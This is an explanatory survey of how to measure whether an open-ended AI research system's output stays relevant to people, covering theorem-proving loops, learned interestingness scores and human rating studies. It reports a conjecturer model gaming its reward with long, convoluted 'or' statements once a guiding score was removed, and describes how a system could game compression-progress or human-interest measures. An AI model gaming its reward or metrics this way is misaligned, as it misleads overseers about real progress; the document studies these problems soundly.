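# Measuring whether an open-ended AI system's research stays relevant to people

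## What is an open-ended system, and what would count as drift?

An open-ended system has no fixed final goal and keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. These things, which researchers call artifacts, may be tasks, programs, theorems, designs, ideas or papers. Biological evolution is the usual example. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) compare it to a single run of an algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years, whereas an ordinary machine-learning program stops once it has solved its problem or failed to. The idea developed in artificial life, a field that builds simulated worlds and studies what evolves in them. It has since spread to wider AI research, where language models can propose the tasks, attempt them and help judge the results.

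An open-ended system has no fixed endpoint against which to measure its progress. It may run for months and accumulate correct new results, yet people may still not know whether any of the work matters to them. Human relevance is the degree to which people can understand, value or use an artifact. Agenda drift is a sustained fall in the human relevance of what the system chooses to work on.

### The loop

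Most such systems repeatedly propose a task, attempt it, judge the result, and store what passes in an archive, which they use as material for the next proposal. Some divide the archive into niches, each holding artifacts of a similar kind. For example, a program that searches for ways a robot can walk might keep the best example it has found of each gait. People supply the seed goals, which are the tasks, questions or aims that the system starts from.

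Stanley and colleagues asked in 2017 whether an algorithm could take a seed set of axioms from a mathematician and keep producing interesting proofs. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple system of this kind. Its archive is a file in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The researchers started the file with definitions of three minor notions from topology (semi-open, α-open and preopen sets) and hid their names so that the language model could not rely on what it had read about them. OpenAI's o3 model then wrote conjectures that built on the file. The Lean software rejected any conjecture that was malformed or already settled by an existing theorem. The model tried to prove each remaining conjecture up to 16 times, using Lean's error messages to guide the next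 attempt. Each conjecture whose proof Lean accepted was added to the file with that proof, and the next round started from the longer file.

The model could re-prove 2,106 of 2,123 theorems that the loop had found when it was given the earlier archive, but only 1,935 when it was given just the definitions.

The same experiment gives a reason not to judge such a system by how much it produces. The team had picked a target in advance, the theorem that the intersection of two α-open sets is α-open, because it is the hardest step in showing that these sets form a topology of their own. Over 20 runs, the loop produced an average of 106 theorems per run and reached the target in five. A simpler program with the same budget, which wrote each statement and its proof in one go, averaged 328 theorems per run and never reached the target. This was only one target, and each run stopped at 14 million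 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), so the experiment leaves open whether the archive would have stayed interesting for longer.

### Novelty, learnability and the observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the definition above, which it states in terms of prediction. A system produces a sequence of artifacts. An observer who has seen the first t of them forms a statistical model and uses it to predict a later one, artifact T. The loss ℓ(t,T) measures how far off that prediction is, and E denotes the average over chance variation in what the system produces. To be open-ended, the system must meet two conditions.

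Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)].

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, every future artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of the history can better predict any given future artifact. This condition is strict because every extra artifact has to help. Hughes and colleagues also offer a weaker version, in which a longer history may fail to help with some small probability.

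The definition requires both novelty and learnability because either condition alone would count some kinds of noisy television as open-ended. A television showing pure static is learnable, since an observer can learn the statistics of the static more and more closely. But once the observer knows those statistics, no later frame is harder to predict on average than any other, so there is no more novelty. If somebody instead keeps switching the television to a random new channel, every switch can bring a surprise, so there is novelty. But the old channels carry no information about the next one, so watching for longer does not help the observer predict it, and the television is not learnable.

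Both conditions depend on the observer, so a system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but could never learn the principles behind them. A superintelligent alien would understand every design and find nothing new in it. A human student of aerospace engineering would be surprised by the designs and learn from them, so of the three, the system is open-ended only for the student. For AI research, Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the pre-eminent observers because the aim is to produce things of value to people.

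If the observer is human, this definition rules out some drift but not all of it. A stream of artifacts that nobody can follow fails the learnability condition. The definition also leaves room for interest, because the observer chooses the loss function and so decides which features of an artifact are worth predicting. A mathematician whose loss registered only new ideas for proofs would find little novelty in an endless supply of longer and longer sums. But if the observer chose a cruder loss that scored the exact wording of each statement, the sums could count as both novel and learnable. Neither novelty nor learnability requires an artifact to be useful, so a system can be open-ended for a human observer and still drift.

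Chen and Li (2026) make a similar point in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They treat all theorems as nodes in a graph and connect two when every prover in a given class succeeds on both at about the same rate. If the graph is well enough connected, and provers generalise from their training as Chen and Li assume, then repeated rounds of conjecturing and proving make the number of provable theorems grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Yet these can be closely related theorems of no fundamental interest, such as ever more complex arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore propose also counting every theorem within a fixed number of steps in the graph from one the prover can already prove. Two provers that can prove equally many theorems can differ greatly on this count. But the count measures only how widely a prover's theorems are spread, and they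 could be spread over many areas of mathematics that interest nobody.

### Where drift can enter

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish three levels of objective. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes for, including the unstated hope that nobody is harmed. The explicit incentives are the pressures that actually drive the search, such as the rule for deciding which artifacts to keep. If the search produces agents that can learn, the agent incentives are whatever those agents come to pursue.

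Their main example is biological evolution, which they analyse as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, not to be intelligent. The agents it produced, human beings, act on hunger and sexual desire. These desires helped our ancestors reproduce but often no longer do so, as obesity and birth control show.

In an ordinary directed search, the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective. For example, a designer who wants a good classifier rewards accuracy. The designer of an open-ended search has to guess which pressures will indirectly lead to worthwhile things. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to regulating an economy, and they expect such indirect control to be harder.

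An ideal objective such as "find interesting mathematics" does not specify which mathematics people want, and what they want can change. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a feedback loop in which people's preferences adapt to what the machine produces. People's approval could then hold steady while the work moved away from anything they had originally wanted.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of drift at the level of explicit incentives. The team trained a solver on 3,323 mathematical problems written in Lean while a second model, the conjecturer, invented practice problems for it. The conjecturer earned reward for problems that the solver could solve only some of the time. In the full system, a third model, the Guide, also scored each invented problem on its clarity and its relation to an unsolved target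 problem. When the team removed the Guide's score from the reward, the conjecturer began producing statements with long conclusions, often made up of many alternatives joined by "or". Fewer than 10% of the original problems had conclusions of that form, but the share among invented problems rose past 80% towards 100%. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length.

Without the Guide, the solver had more solvable practice problems but solved slightly fewer of the targets. Curves fitted to the two runs level off at 67.1% of targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and the team advises caution about differences below 1.1%. Even the unguided version beat a solver trained on the targets alone. But when the team also stopped showing the conjecturer the unsolved targets, the invented problems brought no benefit.

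This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises a system to score well on it. A middling solve rate is a reasonable sign of a good practice problem until a conjecturer trains for thousands of steps to produce problems with that rate. Other systems have had the same difficulty. Chen and Li report that the developers of STP, an earlier self-play prover, had to filter out inelegant and artificially complicated conjectures, and that conjectures in another system, Minimo, grew longer and more complicated without growing deeper.

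Bailey and colleagues could see the decline because they had a fixed list of targets, which a fully open-ended system lacks. Without the list, the same run would have looked successful, because the number of difficult problems was rising and each had a checked proof.

The argument about agent incentives rests on the analogy with evolution. A conjecturer trained for long enough under a flawed reward might acquire a lasting tendency to write convoluted statements, and might keep it after the designer had corrected the reward. None of these experiments tested this conjecture about theorem provers. A gap at this level is also not always a loss. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from people pursuing ends other than reproduction. A system can thus become more relevant to people by departing from its explicit incentives, so drift has to be judged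 by relevance itself rather than by the system's own reward.

### Drift, stagnation, error and danger

Hughes and colleagues write that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, an open-ended system "may rabbit-hole into the obscure theorems, useless proteins" or a few computer applications. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, add that people might not notice this drift. A system's sense of what is interesting could differ from ours, or it could get stuck in a narrow set of artifacts. Because complex artifacts are hard to judge, it might produce "useless, uninteresting artifacts, while humans do not recognize this". People would then waste resources on it, and might even conclude that nothing was left to explore. The 2026 version of the argument uses milder wording and refers to "false signals of advancement".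 These are position papers, which argue that drift could happen but report no instance of an archive that went bad unnoticed. The closest case is the run without the Guide, which the researchers did notice.

Agenda drift is easy to confuse with stagnation, in which the artifacts stop being new, but a drifting system may be as inventive as ever. Hughes and colleagues give an example of stagnation in AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants and whose novelty begins to level off after about a month of training. Stanley and colleagues observe that early novelty-seeking programs stopped producing anything interesting within days, because there are only so many ways to walk or to cross a maze. Drift also differs from narrowing. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tended to cluster on particular topics even when the seed statements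 were diverse. But a system that spent a year on one important conjecture would be narrow without having drifted, and a system working on many topics could still drift.

Error is also different from drift. Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem was worth proving. In the run without the Guide, every unwieldy problem the solver solved had a valid proof. A conjecture may also be false and still concern something mathematicians care about.

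A system can become dangerous without becoming less relevant. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a scientific discovery system that arrives at the recipe for a dangerous new virus. The recipe would be highly relevant, since some people could understand and use it. A fall in relevance mostly wastes time and money. Danger and loss of relevance are still related, though. Hughes and colleagues note that people can oversee a system only if they at least partly understand the significance of what it makes, and a reader who cannot follow an artifact will struggle to judge its worth or its safety.

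### Understood, valued, used

The three parts of human relevance often go together, but they don't have to. Everybody can understand the sum of a longer list of numbers, but hardly anybody values it. The Go program AlphaZero plays moves that are useful even when people don't understand them. According to Hughes and colleagues, studying its unusual style eventually stops improving an average player's own play, though its moves still win. In mathematics, people can value a result for reasons other than its use. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, note that most paths through the space of possible definitions and conjectures lead to trivial or dull results, and that people have long debated what makes the rest interesting. Some writers prize a surprising connection between distant fields and some prize depth and generality,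 neither of which concerns use, while others prize an unexpected application in the real world.

Relevance also depends on circumstances. Stanley and colleagues point out that gears on a bicycle count as an innovation only if there are hills and people who want to climb them. So relevance can fall when people's needs change, even if the system goes on as before.

Researchers have four families of signal with which to look for drift:

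- Human ratings ask people to score the tasks and results directly, or ask a language model to predict those scores (a model of interestingness).
- Archive inspection has an auditor read or sample the stored artifacts to see what kinds of work fill the archive and which niches are growing.
- Semantic distance compares later artifacts with the seed goals by turning each text into a vector that represents its meaning and measuring how far apart the vectors lie.
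- Tests of usefulness check whether the system's work helps with tasks that people wrote, or helps someone outside the system.

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) contains two small examples of the last family. The study describes an agent that builds a library of theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The agent proved what its developers call a meaningful fraction of a set of human-written problems. The developers also gave theorems from the library to a language model as lemmas, and the model's proofs improved. This second test measures use, but by another program rather than by people.

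## What do people single out as worth knowing?

Measuring agenda drift makes sense only if people broadly agree on what is relevant to them and their views stay fairly stable. If every mathematician valued different theorems, they would disagree about whether a change in a system's work was drift or progress. This is easiest to check in mathematics, because a theorem, its proof and the earlier results it rests on are all explicit, and mathematicians leave records of which theorems they think matter.

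### Early discovery programs

Programs that invent mathematics have needed a way to judge what is interesting since the 1970s, and at first their programmers wrote the criteria by hand. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) describes several of these programs. Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) started from 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, and used 242 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to do next. One heuristic rated a concept more interesting if AM had derived it in more than one way. Another rated a concept dull if several attempts to find examples had turned up few. AM arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but with a lot of help. A user could interrupt it and name a concept, which marked the concept as interesting. Of the 43 heuristics for assessing concepts, 33 only passed on interest from somewhere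 else.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) attributes AM's limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, therefore searched for heuristics as well as concepts. Lenat (1983) reports results in eight domains, from number theory to naval fleet design.

Two later programs added to mathematics. Graffiti conjectured inequalities between numerical properties of graphs (networks of points and lines), and kept a conjecture only if it gave a tighter bound than all earlier ones for at least one graph. Researchers investigated its conjectures in more than 60 papers, though Siemion Fajtlowicz, who wrote the program, chose the properties and pruned the list. HR scored concepts by a weighted sum of measures such as novelty and brevity, and the user set the weights. It found 14 interesting number sequences missing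 from the standard encyclopedia, 13 of them apparently new.

The same fact can count for or against a concept under such criteria. Colton and colleagues point out that one program might rate "even prime numbers" interesting because 2 is the only example, while another might rate the concept dull for the same reason. A program also has to judge a concept at once, though its real interest may emerge much later.

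### Learning from what mathematicians select

Instead of writing criteria by hand, researchers can infer them from the choices people make, which economists call revealed preference. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, does this with Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics in Lean. The study covers 237,115 hand-written theorems and uses three labels:

- Main results are the theorems that contributors list as such at the top of each file. There are 3,205.
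- Listed results appear on at least one of four curated lists, which include 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- Named results have a comment that gives them a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684.

The labels overlap very little. For any two labels, only 3% to 10% of the theorems with at least one have both.

Gangloff then described each theorem by features that a computer can calculate as soon as the theorem has a proof. The features of the statement are its length, its number of hypotheses, how improbable its wording is according to a language model, and how far it differs from earlier results. The features of the proof are its size, its length relative to the statement, the length of the longest chain of earlier results it depends on, and how evenly the results it uses are spread across subfields. A separate set of features records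 how much later theorems use the result, which nobody can know when the theorem is first proved.

The model is linear. For a group of people c and a theorem x, the score is

I_c(x) = w_1φ_1(x) + w_2φ_2(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x).

Each φ is one feature, expressed as a percentile within the theorem's subfield, and each w is the weight the group appears to give that feature. Gangloff assumes that the group is more likely to single out a theorem with a higher score, and estimates the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The tests use files that were left out when fitting the weights.

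The measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a theorem people singled out above one from the same subfield that they did not. Random ranking would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

| Basis of the ranking | Main results | Listed results | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
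| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use only | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available at the start | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Together, the features are much better than chance, and better than any single feature, at predicting which theorems mathematicians select. Adding later use changes the AUROC by no more than 0.003. But main results make up little more than 1% of the theorems, and the AUROC does not depend on how rare they are. In a subfield with 10,000 unlisted theorems, an AUROC of 0.783 means that about 2,200 of them would rank above a typical main result. A score like this can show a difference between two large batches of theorems, but it cannot pick out the few that a mathematician ought to read.

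The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, which rated each theorem from 0 to 9 without seeing the theorem's name. It also saw the proofs for a subset of about 24,000 theorems. With the proofs, it did about as well as the features on main and named results, and better than them on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. A stronger current model might well do better.

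### How much of the taste is shared?

To separate shared taste from individual taste, Gangloff fitted one model to all three labels. It has a set of shared weights, w_0, and a small deviation for each group. The share of a group's signal that the shared weights keep is

s_c = (AUROC with w_0 − ½) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − ½).

For main results, the shared weights score 0.758 and the group's own weights score 0.783. Measured from 0.5, the shared weights therefore achieve 0.258/0.283, or 91%, of what the group's own weights do. The share is 99% for listed results and 98% for named ones. The shared weights favour explicit hypotheses, novelty, and a proof that is long for its statement, rests on a deep chain of earlier results and draws on several subfields.

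These percentages apply only to the part of people's choices that the features can predict, and each group's own label helped set the shared weights. A harder test fits the weights to one label and applies them to another. Weights fitted to named results reach 0.706 on main results, which keeps about 73% of the signal above chance. Taste is still largely shared on this test, but less than the headline figures suggest.

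Mathematicians' tastes did not detectably differ by subfield. Weights fitted to a single subfield did slightly worse than weights fitted to all of them, partly because they were based on less data. Tastes did differ between individual mathematicians. Gangloff looked at which results 500 prolific authors chose to state in their introductions, and estimated each author's deviation twice, from separate halves of their papers. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same category. But accounting for an author's taste improved the AUROC by only 0.008.

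The agreement extends in part to libraries with other authors and other logics. In Metamath, the weights learned from Mathlib ranked a list of famous theorems almost as well as Metamath's own weights (0.769 against 0.778). The Mathlib weights did worse than chance (0.416) on results with a name that is not a person's. Most of these are elementary laws such as the commutative law, which has a trivial proof and is used by everybody.

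Studies of mathematical beauty have found much more agreement when people compare items than when they give absolute ratings. Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, asked for comparisons and found agreement within and between groups of British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates. In an earlier study that used absolute ratings, 112 mathematicians rated a proof from a published collection of supposedly perfect proofs, and 60% put it below the midpoint of the scale for beauty. Sa and colleagues suggest that people may have different standards for calling something beautiful and still rank things in the same order. The thesis *What is mathematical beauty?* adds that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree in their judgements but seem to disagree about the criteria. That would explain why weights learned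 from choices work better than any one hand-written rule.

### Where the learned score fails

The score is much weaker outside formal libraries. Gangloff extracted 384,000 results from 20,144 papers and tried to predict which of them the authors had stated in their introductions. Features of the statement alone scored 0.529, barely above chance. Features of the proof scored 0.626, and the judge scored 0.669. Informal proofs leave most of their dependencies unstated, so some of the best features are missing. The comparison is also harder because the authors thought the other results were worth stating as theorems or propositions too. Predicting which numbered results later papers would cite was even harder. Features and judge together scored 0.601, less than the 0.625 from knowing only whether the authors had put a result in the introduction and whether they had called it a theorem or a lemma.

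The score also barely works for choosing between close variants of a theorem. For 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, a language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants, and a prover confirmed that they were true. The features ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, against 21% for a random choice and 34% for the judge. An earlier test without the trivial variants gave 62%, but most of that success came from a leak, which the 33% excludes. The text before a theorem in its file leads up to that theorem, so a language model predicts the real version better there than any variant. When Gangloff tested the weights on a type of variant they had not been fitted to, the weights did little better than chance on weaker versions and generalisations, and ranked special cases above the real theorem 84% of the time.

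This weakness matters for drift because an open-ended system can easily fill its archive with slight variations on a good theorem, and many of them would score about as high as the original.

Definitions are a problem for a different reason. A definition is worth having for the theorems it makes possible, and these don't exist when somebody proposes it. Mathlib's contributors mark 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main ones. The features available at the start predict these with an AUROC of only 0.609 and the judge with 0.549, while later use reaches 0.677. The early features also don't help to predict which definitions people will go on to use. Anyone who checked for drift soon after a system began to invent its own concepts would therefore have little evidence to use.

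Using the score to track a machine's archive over time raises two further problems. The features are percentiles, so they show only how a theorem compares with others in the same collection. If every theorem in the archive became duller at the same rate, percentiles recalculated within the archive would not change. The comparison would need a fixed reference, such as Mathlib from a certain date. The score could also become less reliable once a system optimises for it, as Goodhart's law predicts. Gangloff fitted the weights to theorems that people wrote without trying to score well, but such a system could look for short statements with long, deep and entirely routine proofs.

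### Why selection is an imperfect proxy for value

People single out results for reasons other than how interesting they are. A theorem by a famous author gets more citations than an equally good one by an obscure author. The first version of a result tends to get the name, even if a later version is cleaner. A curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach, and many papers may cite a technical lemma that nobody finds interesting. A good result may also go unnoticed because few people read the paper it is in.

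Gangloff concedes all this but argues that the proxy is still reasonable. Different distortions affect different labels, so a pattern that appears in all three probably doesn't come from any one distortion. The features also leave out who proved a theorem and when. Asking experts directly would produce smaller samples, and the answers would depend on the researcher's question. But comparing labels helps only with distortions that differ between them. If everyone doing the selecting shares a blind spot, the weights will reproduce it. Mathlib covers mostly undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics, and neither applied mathematicians nor scientists who use mathematics are represented.

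### Interest as progress in compression

A rival tradition defines interest without any human selections. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, starts from an observer that tries to describe everything it has seen in as few bits as possible. Let B(D, O(t)) stand for how simple the data D are to observer O at time t. The interest of the data is then the rate at which they are becoming simpler:

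I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t))/∂t.

A dark room is boring because the observer can already describe it completely, and white noise is boring because the observer will never find a shorter description of it. Newton's law of gravity was a discovery because one short rule compressed a huge number of observations of falling objects.

This definition measures progress only after the observer has learned, but an open-ended system has to choose what to work on beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore define interest as expected future progress. They join a new object to the system's compressed record of its past, call the result x, and consider K^r(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps. This length can fall as r grows. Each sudden drop is a breakthrough, and an object is interesting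 if more drops are likely.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber's main theoretical result is that a breakthrough becomes less likely the longer the system has gone without one. If the last breakthrough came at a model complexity of m bits and the search has now reached t bits, the chance of another is roughly 2^−(t−m). Ten more bits without progress cut that chance by a factor of about a thousand. The proof assumes running times far beyond any real computer, so they also ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, about 2.3 billion programs in the largest case. The average remaining progress again shrank as the time since the last breakthrough grew. However, the result depends on what kinds of object the world contains. If short running times are much more probable than long ones, the theory predicts almost no further progress. In the ICML 2026 version of their argument,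 a position paper for a machine-learning conference, they call the effect "highly sensitive" to this assumption.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to using a language model to predict what people would find interesting. People and machines learn differently and know different things, so what teaches a person something may teach a machine nothing, and vice versa. They also doubt that human intuition is a good guide in unexplored fields.

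If they are right, a low score from a measure like Gangloff's could mean either that the system had drifted into trivia or that it was learning quickly in a field people had not yet come to appreciate. A system held to the human score might have to give up its most productive work. This doesn't mean that the system's own compression progress could replace the human measure, because compression progress would detect stagnation but not drift, and it is easy to game. A system that controlled its own data could encrypt a regular sequence, reveal the key to itself, and record an enormous gain. Schmidhuber himself presents curiosity as an aid to solving externally given problems, on the assumption that a better explanation of the past can only help.

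The definition could apply to drift if the observer were a person or a community. An artifact would then be relevant to the extent that it helped them compress what they know. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers use bodies of mathematics as a stand-in. Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, suggest that a theorem is useful if adding it to the known ones lets many more statements be proved in a few steps. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, propose a score that is high where definitions greatly shorten the mathematics, and suggest that an exploring agent could track its average from region to region. This is close to a drift measure that needs no labels. Their other score, which compares the length of a proof with that of its statement, is also high for members of endless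 families of similar theorems that they call "logical curiosities rather than core mathematics".

Gangloff's data allow a partial test of such ideas. One of the features of later use is the amount of text that Mathlib saves by stating a theorem once instead of repeating its proof wherever it is needed:

gain = (number of proofs that use it − 1) × length of proof − length of statement.

Together with the other measures of use, this did not help predict which theorems people select. That counts against this kind of compression as a guide to those choices. It doesn't refute Herrmann and Schmidhuber, whose definition concerns the future progress of a particular learner. Later use does help predict which mathematical definitions people select, so compression may be closer to what people value in definitions.

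### Whose interests, and when?

Almost all this evidence comes from specialists: the formalisers, curators and authors who decide what their own community puts forward. They may be more conservative than the community as a whole. Physicists or engineers may want a theorem for what it lets them calculate, and a funder may care more about applications or solutions to famous problems. These groups could disagree about whether the same archive was drifting, and averaging their views would hide the disagreement.

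The public is harder to consult, but its judgements show some agreement. Sa and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and Steinerberger (2019) in which people matched mathematical arguments to paintings and pieces of music, and agreed more often than chance would predict. Scientific American quotes a researcher who had found that mathematicians disagreed about proofs, and who called the results "quite counterintuitive". In another study, some people who had not studied mathematics after the age of 16 found a few equations beautiful, though they understood hardly any of them. These responses show that people can value something they don't understand, but they give little guidance on what research to pursue.

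Human interests also change. Gangloff treats this as part of what is being measured, because mathematicians do value an area's results more when it becomes fashionable. Some aspects of taste seem to last, though. Weights fitted to papers from 2010–2018 predicted what authors put in their introductions in 2025 and 2026 almost as well as weights fitted to the new papers (0.587 against 0.590). But the weights apply to features of a result's form, such as the length of its proof, and not to its subject. They could stay the same even if mathematicians abandoned one topic for another.

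A drift measure therefore has to specify a date as well as a group of people. A fixed standard will show drift when people's interests have changed and the system has rightly followed them. If the standard is updated to match current opinion, it can miss drift when the system's own output has changed what people want. Scoring the same artifacts against both old and new selections would show how much of an apparent change came from a shift in people's interests, but not whether the system caused that shift.

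## Can people rate the tasks and results directly?

The most direct way to check a system for drift is to show people samples of its work and ask how much the work matters to them. If their ratings of newer work keep falling, the system is drifting by their standards. But ratings also depend on who gives them, what else the raters have just seen and how the work is written up, so a rating study has to separate changes in the work from changes in how people judge it.

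### How a rating study works

Researchers first divide the run into periods, such as months, and draw artifacts at random from each. Neither the system nor its developers should pick the examples, because a system can produce a few impressive results while most of its work declines. The sample should also reflect how much effort went into each task, since agenda drift concerns what the system chooses to work on. If one task used half the computing in a month, a sample that counted every artifact equally would probably miss it.

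The researchers then remove anything that reveals an artifact's date or origin and mix artifacts from different periods. Otherwise, a rater who expects drift may rate later work lower. Style can also reveal the origin or sway the judges. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model rewrite human and AI research ideas in one style, and one of them checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, expert judges then told the two kinds apart 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Hiding the date is harder in an archive, because later artifacts build on earlier ones and often mention them.

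Raters need separate questions about whether they understand an artifact, value it and could use it, because a single overall score doesn't show what they based it on. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with how exciting they found an idea and at only 0.10 with how feasible they thought it was.

Questions about use make most sense to people who might use the work. *Omakase* (2026) describes a program that suggests next steps for research projects. Eight researchers rated suggestions for their own current projects on seven-point scales for relevance, actionability and timeliness, without knowing which system had produced each suggestion. But each person rates different items in this design, so nobody can check whether two raters would have agreed.

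Instead of giving scores, raters can look at two artifacts and say which matters more to them. The research on mathematical beauty suggests that people agree more when they do this. A common way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each artifact i a score s_i and assumes that

P(raters prefer i to j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

Two artifacts with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an artifact that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Comparing artifacts from different months puts all the months on one scale. But the scores are only relative, because a rater who finds both artifacts worthless still has to choose one.

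The researchers also need to measure how much raters agree. If agreement is poor, the study needs more ratings, though the average of a large batch can still be useful because individual differences partly cancel out. If groups with different interests rate differently, each group needs its own average. The last step is to compare the periods and look for a sustained fall in ratings, because a drop in a single month isn't enough to show drift.

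### Why ratings from different months need anchors

If the same people rate the whole run at once, their ratings for different months are directly comparable. But catching drift while the system is still running requires collecting ratings along the way, and these may not be comparable. New raters may be stricter than the old ones. Existing raters may get used to the system's work, or judge each artifact against the rest of its batch. If the whole batch became duller, they might still give the average item a 5.

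Researchers can correct for this with anchor items, a fixed set of artifacts that they mix unlabelled into every round. If N_m is the average rating of new artifacts in month m, and A_m is the average rating of the anchors, the figure to follow is

D_m = N_m − A_m.

Suppose new artifacts average 5.5 in both March and September, while the anchors' average rises from 5.0 to 5.8. The raw scores for new work show no change, but D has fallen from 0.5 to −0.3. The raters have become more generous, which hid the decline.

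Raters who see the same anchors repeatedly will start to recognise them, so researchers should replace a few at a time and keep the rest so that they can compare scores between rounds. If the anchors' scores fall, researchers cannot tell from the scores alone whether raters have become stricter or less interested in the anchors' subjects.

### How experts rated research ideas

Si and colleagues recruited 49 natural language processing researchers, who each wrote one research idea on one of seven topics. A program built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. The study used two sets of 49 AI ideas: the program's highest-ranked ideas, and ideas that a team member picked from its output. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, wrote 298 reviews, two to four for each idea. The reviewers scored each idea's novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected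 effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10, using written definitions of the points on each scale.

The human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, the program's own picks 5.64 and the hand-picked AI ideas 5.81. The difference between AI and human ideas was statistically significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The last test compares each reviewer's scores for AI ideas with their scores for human ideas, so a few harsh reviewers could not have produced the result. AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

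The human ideas were not the best the field could offer. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. A study of drift that compares a system with human work has the same problem, because the result depends on who did the work and how hard they tried.

Agreement between reviewers was low. The team split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half put those ideas on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A few such ratings are very weak evidence about any one artifact, though the same reviews were enough to detect a difference between large groups of ideas.

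### What changed once researchers carried out the ideas

A high rating for a proposal is partly a prediction that it will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested these predictions by having 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study, 19 from humans and 24 from AI. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a four-page paper about it. A new panel of 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews.

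| Average score, 1–10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas scored higher at first but lower at the end, although the final differences were not significant when each idea counted as one data point.

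The human ideas worked much like anchors here, because they could show whether the second panel was stricter than the first. Their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness stayed almost the same, though their overall score fell by 0.63. The AI ideas' overall score fell by 1.35 points more than that.

Chance may explain a little of the 1.76-point fall in excitement scores. Items that happen to score high in one round of noisy ratings tend to score lower in the next. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 5.65 for excitement before anyone carried them out, compared with 5.18 and 5.45 for the two full sets of AI ideas in the earlier study, so chance could account for at most about half a point.

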